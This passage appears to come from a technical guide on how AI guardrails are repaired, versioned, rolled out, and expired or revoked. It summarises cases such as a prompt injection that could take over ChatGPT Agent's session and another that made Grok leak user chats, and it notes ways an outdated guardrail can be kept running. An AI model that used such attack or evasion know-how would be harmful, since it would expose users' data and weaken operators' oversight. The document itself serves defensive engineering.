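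Public records of repairs rarely show whether the company retrained a guardrail or changed something else. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of the fastest repairs. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf. It found two conventional software flaws that, combined with a prompt injection, could let an attacker take control of the agent's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but the speed of a software fix is little evidence of how fast OpenAI can retrain a classifier.

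OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute is more relevant. From May to August 2025, the institute looked for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI fixed some of the problems by retraining classifiers and others by changing the product or how it enforced its rules. In some cases, content bypassed moderation altogether, which retraining could not have fixed. OpenAI doesn't say how long each repair took. The institute also had access to internal tools and information that most researchers who report flaws don't have, which probably made the process faster.

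A flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode took longer to fix. The security company Aurascape (2025) says it reported the flaw on 4 August 2025, and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and fixed it within two weeks. The announcement also promotes Aurascape's own product, but the company had little reason to make OpenAI look slow.

The longest delay involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, found a prompt injection that made Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, Utevsky says that xAI learned of it on 3 June 2026 and acknowledged the report, but gave no date for a fix. Utevsky tried again on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared.

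That is at least 78 days, compared with 24 hours for the slower of Sangfor's automated rounds. The reports don't explain the delay, and restricting where Grok could send data might have worked better than retraining a guardrail. Faster guardrail training also can't shorten a delay caused by a company being slow to act on a report.

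## How can a guardrail update be released without breaking the application?

An operator can avoid most of the risk of breaking the application by testing each update on stored prompts, running it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and then letting it block prompts for a small share of users before everyone else. These steps can take a week or more, much longer than the roughly one day Sangfor takes to retrain its guardrail. Skipping them to respond faster to a spreading attack is dangerous, because security companies have disabled their customers' computers by sending a faulty update to everyone at once.

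### Updates that reached everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. CrowdStrike's software watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company released new versions of the software, including its machine-learning models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of small data files describing new attack patterns. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty data file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27.

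CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a miscount. The patterns in this file could refer to 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never read it. A pattern added on 19 July required a particular value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

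CrowdStrike had done a lot of testing, but its 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st field. A separate checking program approved the new patterns because it, too, was written to expect 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on that program and the success of earlier patterns instead of running the new ones in the software that would read them. Trying the file on a single Windows computer would probably have revealed the fault.

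A staged release would have limited the damage even without that test, because the crashes came quickly. If the first group had been 1% of computers, CrowdStrike could have stopped the release before it reached the other 99%. Withdrawing the file helped only computers that hadn't received it yet. The number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike didn't return to roughly 99% of its earlier level until about 29 July, ten days later.

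An antivirus update that McAfee released in April 2010 is closer to a typical guardrail failure, because it caused a false positive. The update flagged svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, as a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported that affected computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection. McAfee's central management tool had helped spread the update through company networks, but it couldn't repair computers it could no longer reach.

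AFP's *McAfee* (2010) reports that McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. According to a second-hand account on the blog 404 Tech Support (2010), an engineer had altered the environment to match one customer's computers and nobody restored it, which hid the problem on Windows XP Service Pack 3.

A small trial release could have missed this fault. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) notes that the fault apparently affected only that version of Windows, and only when a scanning option that is off by default was turned on. McAfee first estimated that it had hit less than 0.5% of customers. At that rate, a random trial group of 1,000 computers would have had fewer than five failures on average. The failed computers would also have been offline, so McAfee would have had to notice that they had stopped reporting.

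For a guardrail, the equivalent of svchost.exe is text that appears in every request, such as the application's own standing instructions. A new version that mistakes this text for a prompt injection will block every request. Release tests should therefore use complete requests in the form the guardrail will receive, not just users' messages.

Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure with a machine-learning classifier that scores how likely web requests are to come from bots. Cloudflare replaced one of the classifier's data files every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled this file with duplicates, which made it too large for the software that read it (Cloudflare, 2025). On Cloudflare's newer system, visitors got error pages. On the older one, websites stayed up but every request got a score of zero,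 so customers with rules against bots blocked many real people. Staff first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by putting back an earlier copy of the file.

### What a version number should identify

An operator can restore the previous guardrail only by knowing everything that affected its decisions. A guardrail's version number should therefore identify:

- **The weights**, down to the exact files, since a compressed copy of the same model can give different scores.
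- **The prompt template**, which is the wording that surrounds each input when the guardrail is itself a language model. Changing it can change the scores even if the weights stay the same.
- **The harm categories** and their definitions.
- **The threshold** for each category, with the false positive rate it gave and the kind of traffic used to measure it.
- **The model and software it was tested with.** For a probe, this means the exact model whose activations it reads.

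OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* shows why a guardrail release has to cover more than the model's weights. The upgrade added harm categories and recalibrated the scores to reflect the probability that content belongs to a category. An application that kept its old threshold would have applied it to scores with a different meaning, and one that checked only the old categories would have ignored the new ones.

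An earlier McAfee failure shows that whether a data file causes damage can depend on the software that loads it. In July 2009, an updated data file made some scanners flag essential Windows files as malware. Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009) reports that the problem seemed to affect only people with an old version of the scanner.

AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a way to call Amazon's guardrails without tracking version numbers. The API returns scores between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. This is convenient, but the developer can't record which guardrail version the threshold was set for. Where a version number exists, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend logging the model version and the safety detector's output. An operator can then trace a wrongful block to a particular release.

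### Separate schedules for rules and models

A new text rule affects only the prompts that match it, and removing the rule restores the earlier behaviour exactly. New model weights can change the score of every prompt, so they need a new threshold and much more testing. It therefore makes sense to release rules often and models rarely, with separate version numbers. If they are always released together, an urgent rule has to wait for the next model, or a model is released with the rule before it has been fully tested.

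CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had this separation, but they treated data updates as too minor to need a staged release. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare acknowledged that its software releases had to pass several checks while changes to settings and data spread worldwide in seconds. Both companies now release data updates in stages too. A rule can go through its stages faster than a model, but a badly written rule can still block every request.

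The software that reads an update can also help protect the application. Cloudflare (2026) says that if its bot classifier received an unreadable file again, the system would keep using the old one. A guardrail should do the same, because one that is a few hours out of date is much better than none.

### Testing on stored prompts

A release begins with regression tests, which check that the new version still catches old attacks. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's October 2026 talk for the conference organiser SecWest describes a guardrail whose new versions ship only if they catch as many attacks as before and keep false positives within a set budget. Sangfor's F1-based rule has no such budget.

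An update can raise the overall catch rate and still let through attacks that the old version caught. Suppose the old version catches 450 of 500 stored attacks and the new one catches 455. The new version might catch 25 attacks that the old one missed, but miss 20 that the old one caught. If all 20 use the same exploit, an old jailbreak works again, and anyone who kept a copy can use it. Operators should therefore compare the two versions attack by attack and check whether the newly missed attacks have something in common.

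The next test uses harmless traffic and needs many prompts. Suppose the old version blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts and the new one blocks 0.4%. In a test with 1,000 harmless prompts, the new version would block four on average, but about 9% of the time it would block one or none and look no worse than the old one. With 10,000 prompts, the two versions would block about 10 and 40 on average, a difference that is easy to see.

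### Resetting the threshold

At one million harmless requests a day, the increase in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.4% means 4,000 wrongful blocks instead of 1,000. The new version may be giving higher scores to everything, in which case the operator can fix the problem by raising the threshold.

To find the new threshold, the operator runs the new version on $N$ stored harmless prompts and chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

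$$\frac{\text{number of prompts with a score above } t}{N} \leq 0.001.$$

With 100,000 prompts, a 0.1% false positive rate allows 100 wrongful blocks. The operator sorts the scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 101st. Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different threshold, so the true false positive rate is likely to be between about 0.08% and 0.12%. With only 10,000 prompts, the range is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

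Raising the threshold also lets more attacks through, so the operator has to measure attack detection again. These figures are invented:

| Version | Threshold | Wrongful blocks per day | Recent attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 1,000 | 85% |
| New, same threshold | 0.80 | 4,000 | 95% |
| New, reset threshold | 0.93 | 1,000 | 90% |

Only half of the apparent ten-point improvement remains once both versions block the same number of harmless prompts. If the last figure had been 84%, the new version would have been worse than the old one for this application. The operator should also check the attack that prompted the update, because its scores may fall between the old threshold and the new one. In that case, a text rule aimed at the attack might stop it without blocking more harmless prompts.

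Attacks among the stored prompts can make the threshold too high. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 unsorted prompts contain about 100 attacks, and a good guardrail will give most of them its highest scores. A threshold that leaves 100 prompts above it might then block only ten harmless ones and miss many attacks that a lower threshold would catch. Reading the 200 or so highest-scoring prompts and removing the attacks solves this problem. The collection must also include harmless prompts that the old version blocked. The new version probably blocks many of them too, so leaving them out makes its false positive rate look too low.

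A supplier can't do all of this for its customers. It could rescale the new scores so that an old threshold blocks the same share of the supplier's test traffic. But a bank and a games company receive different prompts, so each would still have to check the result on its own traffic.

### From silent running to full release

In silent running, the new version scores live prompts alongside the current one but blocks nothing. Providers of website firewalls already test new rules this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tests proposed firewall rules on customers' traffic for about a week, counting what each rule would have caught and adjusting rules that cause false positives. The test covers only customers on the default version, so AWS learns less about the traffic of those who have pinned an older one. Cloudflare follows a similar weekly cycle. According to its *WAF changelog overview*,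 new rules only record matches in the first week and take their intended action in the second.

Amazon's guardrails have a related feature called detect mode. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes it as a way to preview what a customer's settings would catch before they take effect. A customer could use it to compare a stricter setting with the current one on real prompts.

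Running the new version silently alongside the current one shows the operator which prompts they disagree on, but it doesn't prevent crashes. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed computers even if its patterns had only been used to count matches, because the software still had to read them. The silent copy should therefore run on separate machines, where a crash can't stop the current guardrail.

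The new version can then start blocking prompts for a small share of users. With one million harmless requests a day, a 1% share is 10,000 requests. At false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, the expected number of wrongful blocks is:

| Length of trial | At 0.1% | At 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| One day | 10 | 40 |

An hour is too short to tell the two rates apart. After a day, staff can read the blocked prompts, set aside the real attacks and count the rest. Stopping the release at 20 wrongful blocks would almost always catch the worse version, and would stop an equally good one only about once in 290 releases. This assumes that the blocks are independent, so ten blocks of one persistent user shouldn't count as ten. The trial would cause about 30 extra wrongful blocks, compared with 3,000 for a day of full release.

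The 1% of traffic in the trial contains too few attacks to reliably measure how many the new version misses, so the update has to pass its attack-detection tests before this stage. The operator should also assign each account to one version, since an attacker whose requests alternate between the two could retry a prompt until the weaker one lets it through.

If the trial goes well, the operator can release the update to, say, 10% of users, then half, then all. Cloudflare releases its software to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and automatically reverses a release if its metrics get worse. Employees are useful for finding crashes but a poor sample for measuring false positives, because they probably use an application differently from its customers.

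The operator should also keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back to it, restoring its weights, template and threshold together. Staff must be able to reach the controls during a failure. In November 2025, many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a service that the outage had disabled. If a company's engineers manage releases through an AI assistant, that assistant shouldn't depend on the guardrail they are replacing.

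Returning to the old version also reopens the gap the update was meant to close. A temporary text rule can cover part of that gap while developers repair the new version. If neither version works, the application must either let prompts through unchecked or refuse them all. Cloudflare chose to let traffic through if its bot classifier has no usable file, which is reasonable for a website but not for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Developers have to program this choice because a failed check may not return a negative result. OpenAI warns that a moderation result can contain an error instead of scores.

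### Automatic updates, deadlines and emergencies

Once the supplier has finished its staged release, customers can receive the new version automatically or switch to it when they are ready. Automatic updating is faster, but an application's threshold can suddenly be wrong for the new version. Customers can avoid this by pinning the old version until they are ready to switch, and a deadline for switching keeps them from running it for years.

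AWS lets customers of its firewall either follow the default version of a managed rule group or pin a specific one. AWS updates the default when it decides that a newer version protects better, while a pinned version normally stays the same until it expires. AWS's *Version expiration for managed rule groups* describes a daily countdown to expiration that customers can monitor. When it reaches zero, AWS moves them to the default version. Customers who ignored the countdown then get a version they have never tested, so the deadline helps only if someone tests that version beforehand.

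An emergency channel shortens or skips the usual stages. AWS reserves the right to do this for critical security risks and promises as much notice as possible. An emergency release can start by logging matches without blocking them. On 18 November 2026, Cloudflare issued six emergency rules against attacks on a newly found software flaw. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the rules only logged matches by default because of the risk of false positives. Customers in serious danger could turn on blocking themselves.

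Whether to skip silent running depends on how much harm each successful attack does. Suppose releasing an update untested would stop ten attacks but cause 3,000 extra wrongful blocks each day. Skipping the test is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 300 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The theft of someone's private email might do that much harm, but an offensive poem surely wouldn't.

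This comparison leaves out the chance that a rushed update breaks the whole application. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare hurried out a change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The resulting outage took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Even an emergency update should run on a test machine and then on a small share of traffic for a few minutes, which is long enough to reveal most crashes.

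The right combination depends mainly on what a missed attack could do:

| Possible harm from a missed attack | Routine updates | When an attack is spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or embarrassing text | Pinned version with a deadline of about 90 days | Wait for the next normal release |
| Stolen data or unauthorised payments | Automatic, after a full staged release | Blocking rule within hours, with fewer permissions for the AI agent |
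| Help with weapons that could kill many people | Automatic, with the shortest safe stages | Block at once and accept many wrongful blocks, or switch the feature off |

The deadlines are based on judgement, not measurement. For applications where a wrongful block can do serious harm, such as a medical advice line, a pinned version with a deadline of a week or two is better than automatic updating, because developers should test each new version on their own traffic before it goes live.

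Emergency rules also need an expiry date, because people write them quickly and test them lightly. Once an attack is in the news, a rule that blocks a suspicious phrase may also block ordinary questions about the attack. If each rule expires after two weeks unless it passes the normal tests, the operator has to either justify it or replace it with a retrained guardrail.

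## How can an outdated guardrail be made to stop running?

A supplier can stop a hosted guardrail by switching it off, but no supplier appears to have a way to stop the copies that customers have downloaded. Those copies could be made to expire after a short time unless the supplier renews them, as trust does in web certificates and software update systems. It is harder to decide what an application should do once its guardrail has expired, because refusing every request can do more harm than running a guardrail that is a week out of date.

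### Deprecation, shutdown and revocation

Deprecation is advice to move to a newer version while the old one keeps working. In a shutdown, the supplier's servers stop answering requests for the old version. Revocation is a signal that customers must stop using a released version. It can stop copies on customers' own machines, but only if software on those machines checks for the signal and acts on it.

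OpenAI retires models by deprecating them and then shutting them down. It promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. Its model list has an optional field for the shutdown date, so an application could check daily whether its model is scheduled for shutdown. The November 2026 list of coming shutdowns includes no moderation model.

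OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would retire its older moderation models, and it ended access to them on 27 October, according to an issue page at Drupal (2025), a project that makes software for building websites. Some developers had tried to stay current by using a name that OpenAI could point at newer models. This didn't help, because OpenAI had pointed both "latest" and "stable" at the same deprecated snapshot and gave the replacement a new name, omni-moderation.

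A patch for Drupal's OpenAI module was only 439 bytes long, but a volunteer didn't post it until 4 December, 38 days after the shutdown. In the meantime, sites still calling the old models presumably received errors. If a site treated an error as approval, it would have published every comment unchecked. A shutdown reliably ends the use of an old guardrail but doesn't install a newer one.

Google is closing its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as the loss of a measurement tool, since researchers also relied on the scores.

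Developers can only deprecate a guardrail that users have already downloaded. Existing copies of the original Prompt Guard and of LLM Guard, for example, still run. Even deleting the files from Hugging Face would stop only new downloads.

### What a signature proves

Before an application stops running a guardrail in response to a signal, it has to verify that the signal came from the supplier. Otherwise, an attacker could switch the guardrail off with a fake signal. Digital signatures solve this problem, and suppliers have begun to sign model files too.

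The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how a supplier signs a model. For each file, the supplier computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and then signs the list of hashes with a private key. The customer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files, and accepts the model only if they all match. These checks show who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since.

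A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a system in which the supplier's signing certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, but anyone can verify the signature at any later time. If Protect AI had signed its injection detector in April 2024, the signature would still be valid today. A supplier can also sign claims about a model, such as its benchmark score, but these describe the model on the day of signing. The signature on a guardrail's catch rate therefore stays valid even if the guardrail no longer achieves that rate.

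Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF has also tested automatic signing of uploads with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. The software for signing and checking models is still young, and the package record for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) classes it as alpha.

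Customers also have to check the signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), this is still a manual step when servers download models. The paper notes, however, that an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, can check a model before the server starts.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing everything from the training data to each answer. The proposal includes a way to revoke stolen signing keys, but that wouldn't stop a stale guardrail whose key is still secure. It also suggests an optional check against a list of approved model versions, which could exclude stale ones, but doesn't specify who would maintain the list or how.

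### How to detect a withheld update

Signatures remain valid after a release is outdated, so an attacker who controls part of the network can send an old release that is still correctly signed. In a rollback attack, the victim installs a version older than the one they already had. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same old information, so the victim never learns that an update exists.

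The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates that dates back to 2009, addresses both attacks by dividing the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Replacing a stolen key |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files on offer, such as a guardrail's weights | Detecting altered files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists | Preventing mixtures of old and new lists |
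| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot | Revealing withheld updates |

An automatic process signs the timestamp often, so the timestamp key has to be on a networked computer. The other keys should stay offline, and a role can require signatures from several keys. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can't make anyone install a fake guardrail.

When an application looks for an update, it first brings its list of trusted keys up to date. It then downloads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list, in that order. It rejects any of these files if the signature is wrong, the expiry date has passed or the version number is lower than the one it already has. Finally, it downloads the guardrail and checks its hash. (A supplier that deliberately returns to an earlier guardrail can list the old files in a new targets list with a higher version number.)

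The expiry dates apply to these signed lists, not to the guardrail itself. The specification requires an application to detect that it can't update, but lets its developers decide how it responds. It doesn't require an expired guardrail to stop running, so that rule would have to be added.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls expiring timestamps "by far the most controversial part" of the design, because they address the narrow threat of freeze attacks. They would be more widely useful for guardrails, because the same check would also reveal a firewall change or a broken updater, which are probably much more common than freeze attacks.

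### A seven-day expiry

Suppose a supplier signs a new timestamp every day, each valid for seven days, and an application checks for it daily. A firewall change then cuts the application off:

| Day | What happens | What the application can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It fetches a timestamp that expires on day 7 | Version 11 is current |
| 1 | The firewall change blocks the update server | Its daily check has failed |
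| 3 | The supplier releases version 12 to stop a new jailbreak | Nothing new |
| 7 | The stored timestamp expires | It can no longer confirm that version 11 is current |

The application runs version 11 for four days after version 12 comes out. Without an expiry date, it might keep running it for months. If the failed check on day 1 alerts staff, they have six days to repair the connection before anything stops.

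More generally, if each timestamp is valid for $L$ days, the supplier signs one every $s$ days and the application checks every $c$ days, the time $T$ from losing contact to expiry is

$$L - s - c \;\le\; T \;\le\; L.$$

With these figures, $T$ is between five and seven days. A shorter $L$ reveals a lost connection sooner but leaves less time to fix it.

The application also needs to compare the stored expiry date with its own clock, because an attacker could keep resending the timestamp from day 0 instead of blocking the server. Under the specification, an application that receives a timestamp with a version number it already has ends the check without an error.

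Expiry on day 7 shows that the application has lost contact, not that its guardrail is stale. The expiry would happen even if version 12 didn't exist. The opposite error is also possible, since an automatic process could keep confirming that an April 2024 detector is the latest version long after everyone had stopped working on it. Giving the targets list its own expiry date, perhaps 90 days, would help. The list's key is offline, so a person has to renew the list, and an abandoned guardrail would eventually expire.

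Suppliers can also fail to renew on time. Joomla, a program for building websites, uses The Update Framework for its updates. On 13 June 2026, a user reported on Joomla's issue tracker that an update had failed because the project's timestamp had expired that morning. Three days later, the user wrote that the problem was gone. Joomla sites kept running in the meantime, but if they had been set to stop at expiry, one missed renewal could have taken them all offline.

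### Lessons from web certificates

A web certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if browsers receive that information. For years, many browsers checked a certificate's status with the issuer when they connected to a site and accepted the certificate if they got no response. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls this "soft fail". A browser that uses "hard fail" rejects any certificate whose status it can't determine.

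Soft fail gave little protection because an attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually block the browser's check with the issuer too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, compares these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". But hard fail would have broken ordinary connections. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often blocks every site except its sign-in page until a guest signs in, so the browser can't reach the issuer to check that page's certificate. An outage at an issuer would also have made its customers' sites unreachable.

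*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that browsers often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. Mobile browsers never checked. Issuers had revoked about 8% of the certificates that websites were serving, though that share was probably unusually high because the study period included Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed keys across the web.

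The industry has since moved towards shorter certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum from 398 days to 47, in stages from March 2026 to March 2029. No issuer or browser maker voted against it. The ballot argues that revocation depends on several parties acting promptly, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, now offers optional certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, planned to leave out the addresses used to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because these certificates expire so soon. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days as of July 2026.

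Revocation can work if browsers receive the list of revoked certificates in advance. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed list of all the revoked certificates in public logs, about four million. Firefox stores the list on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours. An attacker then has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking a single check of a certificate's status. The updates average 300 kB a day, half the size of Chrome's daily list, which covered only about 1% of revocations.

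### A design for guardrails

A guardrail supplier could combine both approaches. Every day, the application would fetch a small signed file that lists the current version and the withdrawn ones, and expires after a week. A list of 1,000 withdrawn versions would take only about 32 kB, since a typical hash is 32 bytes. No guardrail supplier appears to offer this. Suppliers currently issue deprecation notices, shut down hosted versions and sign some downloadable models.

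A guardrail's permission to run should expire, and the supplier should be able to renew that permission without releasing a new model, just as a website can renew its certificate without changing how the site works. A new model would need a new threshold and fresh tests, which customers could hardly manage every week.

Expiry dates are also harder to enforce for guardrails than for certificates. A website's owner can't switch off the expiry check in visitors' browsers, but an application's developer usually controls both the guardrail and the code that checks its expiry date, and can delete the check. Expiry would therefore help developers who forget to update, but it couldn't force an update on those who have decided against it.

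When an application runs on a user's own device, the user can block guardrail updates by turning off the Wi-Fi. If the app keeps working when it can't check whether its guardrail is out of date, the user can keep the old guardrail for as long as they like. Someone typing a jailbreak into a bank's website can't block the bank's updates this way.

### What should happen after expiry?

| Response | Main drawback | Where it fits best |
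|---|---|---|
| Block all traffic | A supplier's mistake can take the application down | Models that could help someone make a weapon |
| Continue with a warning | The old guardrail may run for months | Applications that only produce low-risk text |
| Reduce what the application may do | Developers have to build and test a second mode | AI agents that can send messages or spend money |

Blocking all traffic is usually out of proportion to the risk from an outdated guardrail. The share of jailbreaks missed by the detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged rose by about 0.14 percentage points each week. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, one more week without an update would let through about one extra attack a week. Blocking all traffic would turn away 99,900 harmless prompts every day. A sudden new jailbreak could make the old guardrail much worse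 than this average, but the jailbreak would have to be very damaging to justify a complete stop.

Warnings are easy to add, but people ignore them, judging by how many computers have expired antivirus software. A warning should go to a named staff member, because the application's users can't update a guardrail that runs on its servers.

For most AI agents, reducing permissions is the best compromise. A bank's assistant could still explain how a mortgage works but would stop making transfers. An email assistant could still summarise messages but would need the user's approval to send one. A prompt injection that got past the old guardrail could then do less damage, although it could still put false information in a summary.

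Revocation should trigger a stronger response than expiry, because it means the supplier knows of a specific problem, whereas an expired timestamp might only mean that a firewall is misconfigured. The signed list could include a severity level, so that a version with a hidden backdoor stops at once and an old one loses some permissions after a month.

### Offline devices

A device without a network connection can't renew anything, and it may not have the correct date either. Fuchsia's *RFC-0134* (2021) describes how devices running Fuchsia, a Google operating system, use their software's approximate build date until they get the time from a network or a hardware clock. That date may be months old. If the update server's certificate is newer, the device rejects it as not yet valid, and if the clock never gets corrected, the device can never update again. Fuchsia's engineers chose to accept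 such certificates, reasoning that this added little risk.

If the clock is slow, an expiring guardrail keeps running past its expiry date. Users can also set the clock back on purpose. The application can limit both problems by storing the latest date found in any signed file and never treating the current time as earlier than that.

Sites that deliberately keep their computers offline could bring in the signed file by hand, along with any new guardrail, and use a longer expiry, such as 90 days. The longer period is easier to justify there because an injection can't send stolen data over the internet. A device that people depend on in an emergency should never block everything just because its guardrail has expired.

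### The power this gives suppliers

If applications stop when their supplier withholds a signature, the supplier can switch off all its customers' applications at once. It might do so by mistake, under a court order, in a dispute over fees or because it has gone out of business. Someone who stole enough of the supplier's keys could do the same.

Forced updates would also give the supplier more influence over what customers' applications may discuss. A customer who disagreed with Sangfor's labels on territorial claims, for example, would have to accept them if the earlier version stopped working.

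Customers can keep most of this power by deciding in their own code what happens after expiry, as The Update Framework allows. The supplier then controls only the signal that a version has expired. A large company could also run its own update server and sign each guardrail after testing it. Its applications would keep working if the supplier disappeared, but the company would have to notice for itself when a version had become too old to renew.

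## Is fast updating enough?

Fast updating is enough when each successful attack does little harm and the damage builds up over many uses. It isn't enough when a single attack can do serious damage, because developers can fix a vulnerability only after someone has found it.

A rough formula shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose attackers try a new attack $n$ times a day, the guardrail misses a share $m$ of those attempts, the exposure window lasts $T$ days, and each success does an amount of harm $h$. The total harm is then

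$$H = n \cdot m \cdot T \cdot h$$

Some researchers think no fixed defence lasts, so operators should concentrate on shortening $T$. Others think better training can lower $m$ even for unseen attacks. A third group thinks attackers can beat any filter, so developers should design applications that keep $h$ small.

In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a day, half of them succeed, and each success costs \$100. If the classifier takes 30 days to update, the loss over that time is \$30,000. Updating it in three days reduces the loss to \$3,000. With a 30-day update, the loss would also be \$3,000 if only 5% of attempts succeeded or if each success cost \$10.

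### Responding after the first success

The best argument for fast updating is that fixed defences have a poor record. Peng and colleagues, who proposed the Rapid Response method, point to image recognition, where researchers have spent longer studying inputs designed to fool a model. They cite an assessment that a decade of work and thousands of papers led to "limited progress". An operator who responds quickly doesn't have to predict new attacks.

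Peng and colleagues also say their approach is more likely to work if an attacker has to use the jailbroken model many times over a long period, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. Either would give the operator time to notice. A fraudster who needs thousands of scam messages fits the first condition well, but an injection that leaks a private email doesn't, nor does someone who needs one missing step in making a weapon.

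Amazon researchers found a way to make Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded in June 2026 with export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls 19 days later and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

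This is good evidence that a company can repair a guardrail within weeks, but the 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone during the repair, so nobody could use the attack on it then, but few companies would make a model unavailable for every new jailbreak.

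A quick response also requires someone to read the reports. On 5 December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company didn't answer emails about such problems. This is only one person's account, from a researcher who had described several ways around the chatbots' protections in July.

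### Training for attacks nobody has seen

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most developed attempt to make a guardrail hold against new attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the original version as follows:

1. Staff write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
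2. A language model without safety training writes harmful and harmless requests for every category, along with answers to them.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers fine-tune one classifier for prompts and another for answers, adding harmless text from contractors to limit false positives.

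Unlike Rapid Response, which starts from an observed jailbreak, this method starts from the forbidden subject, so its training data can cover many ways of disguising a request before anyone has used them.

In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with classifiers and 14% without them. Sharma and colleagues had kept some of the attack techniques out of the training data, so the classifiers also had to recognise unfamiliar kinds of attack. Larger training sets and more varied rewriting both improved the results. These findings support the case for broad training, although Anthropic's researchers chose the attacks, and the classifiers had to cover only chemical weapons. Guardrails often generalise badly to unfamiliar inputs, and one subject is presumably easier to cover thoroughly than every kind of harm.

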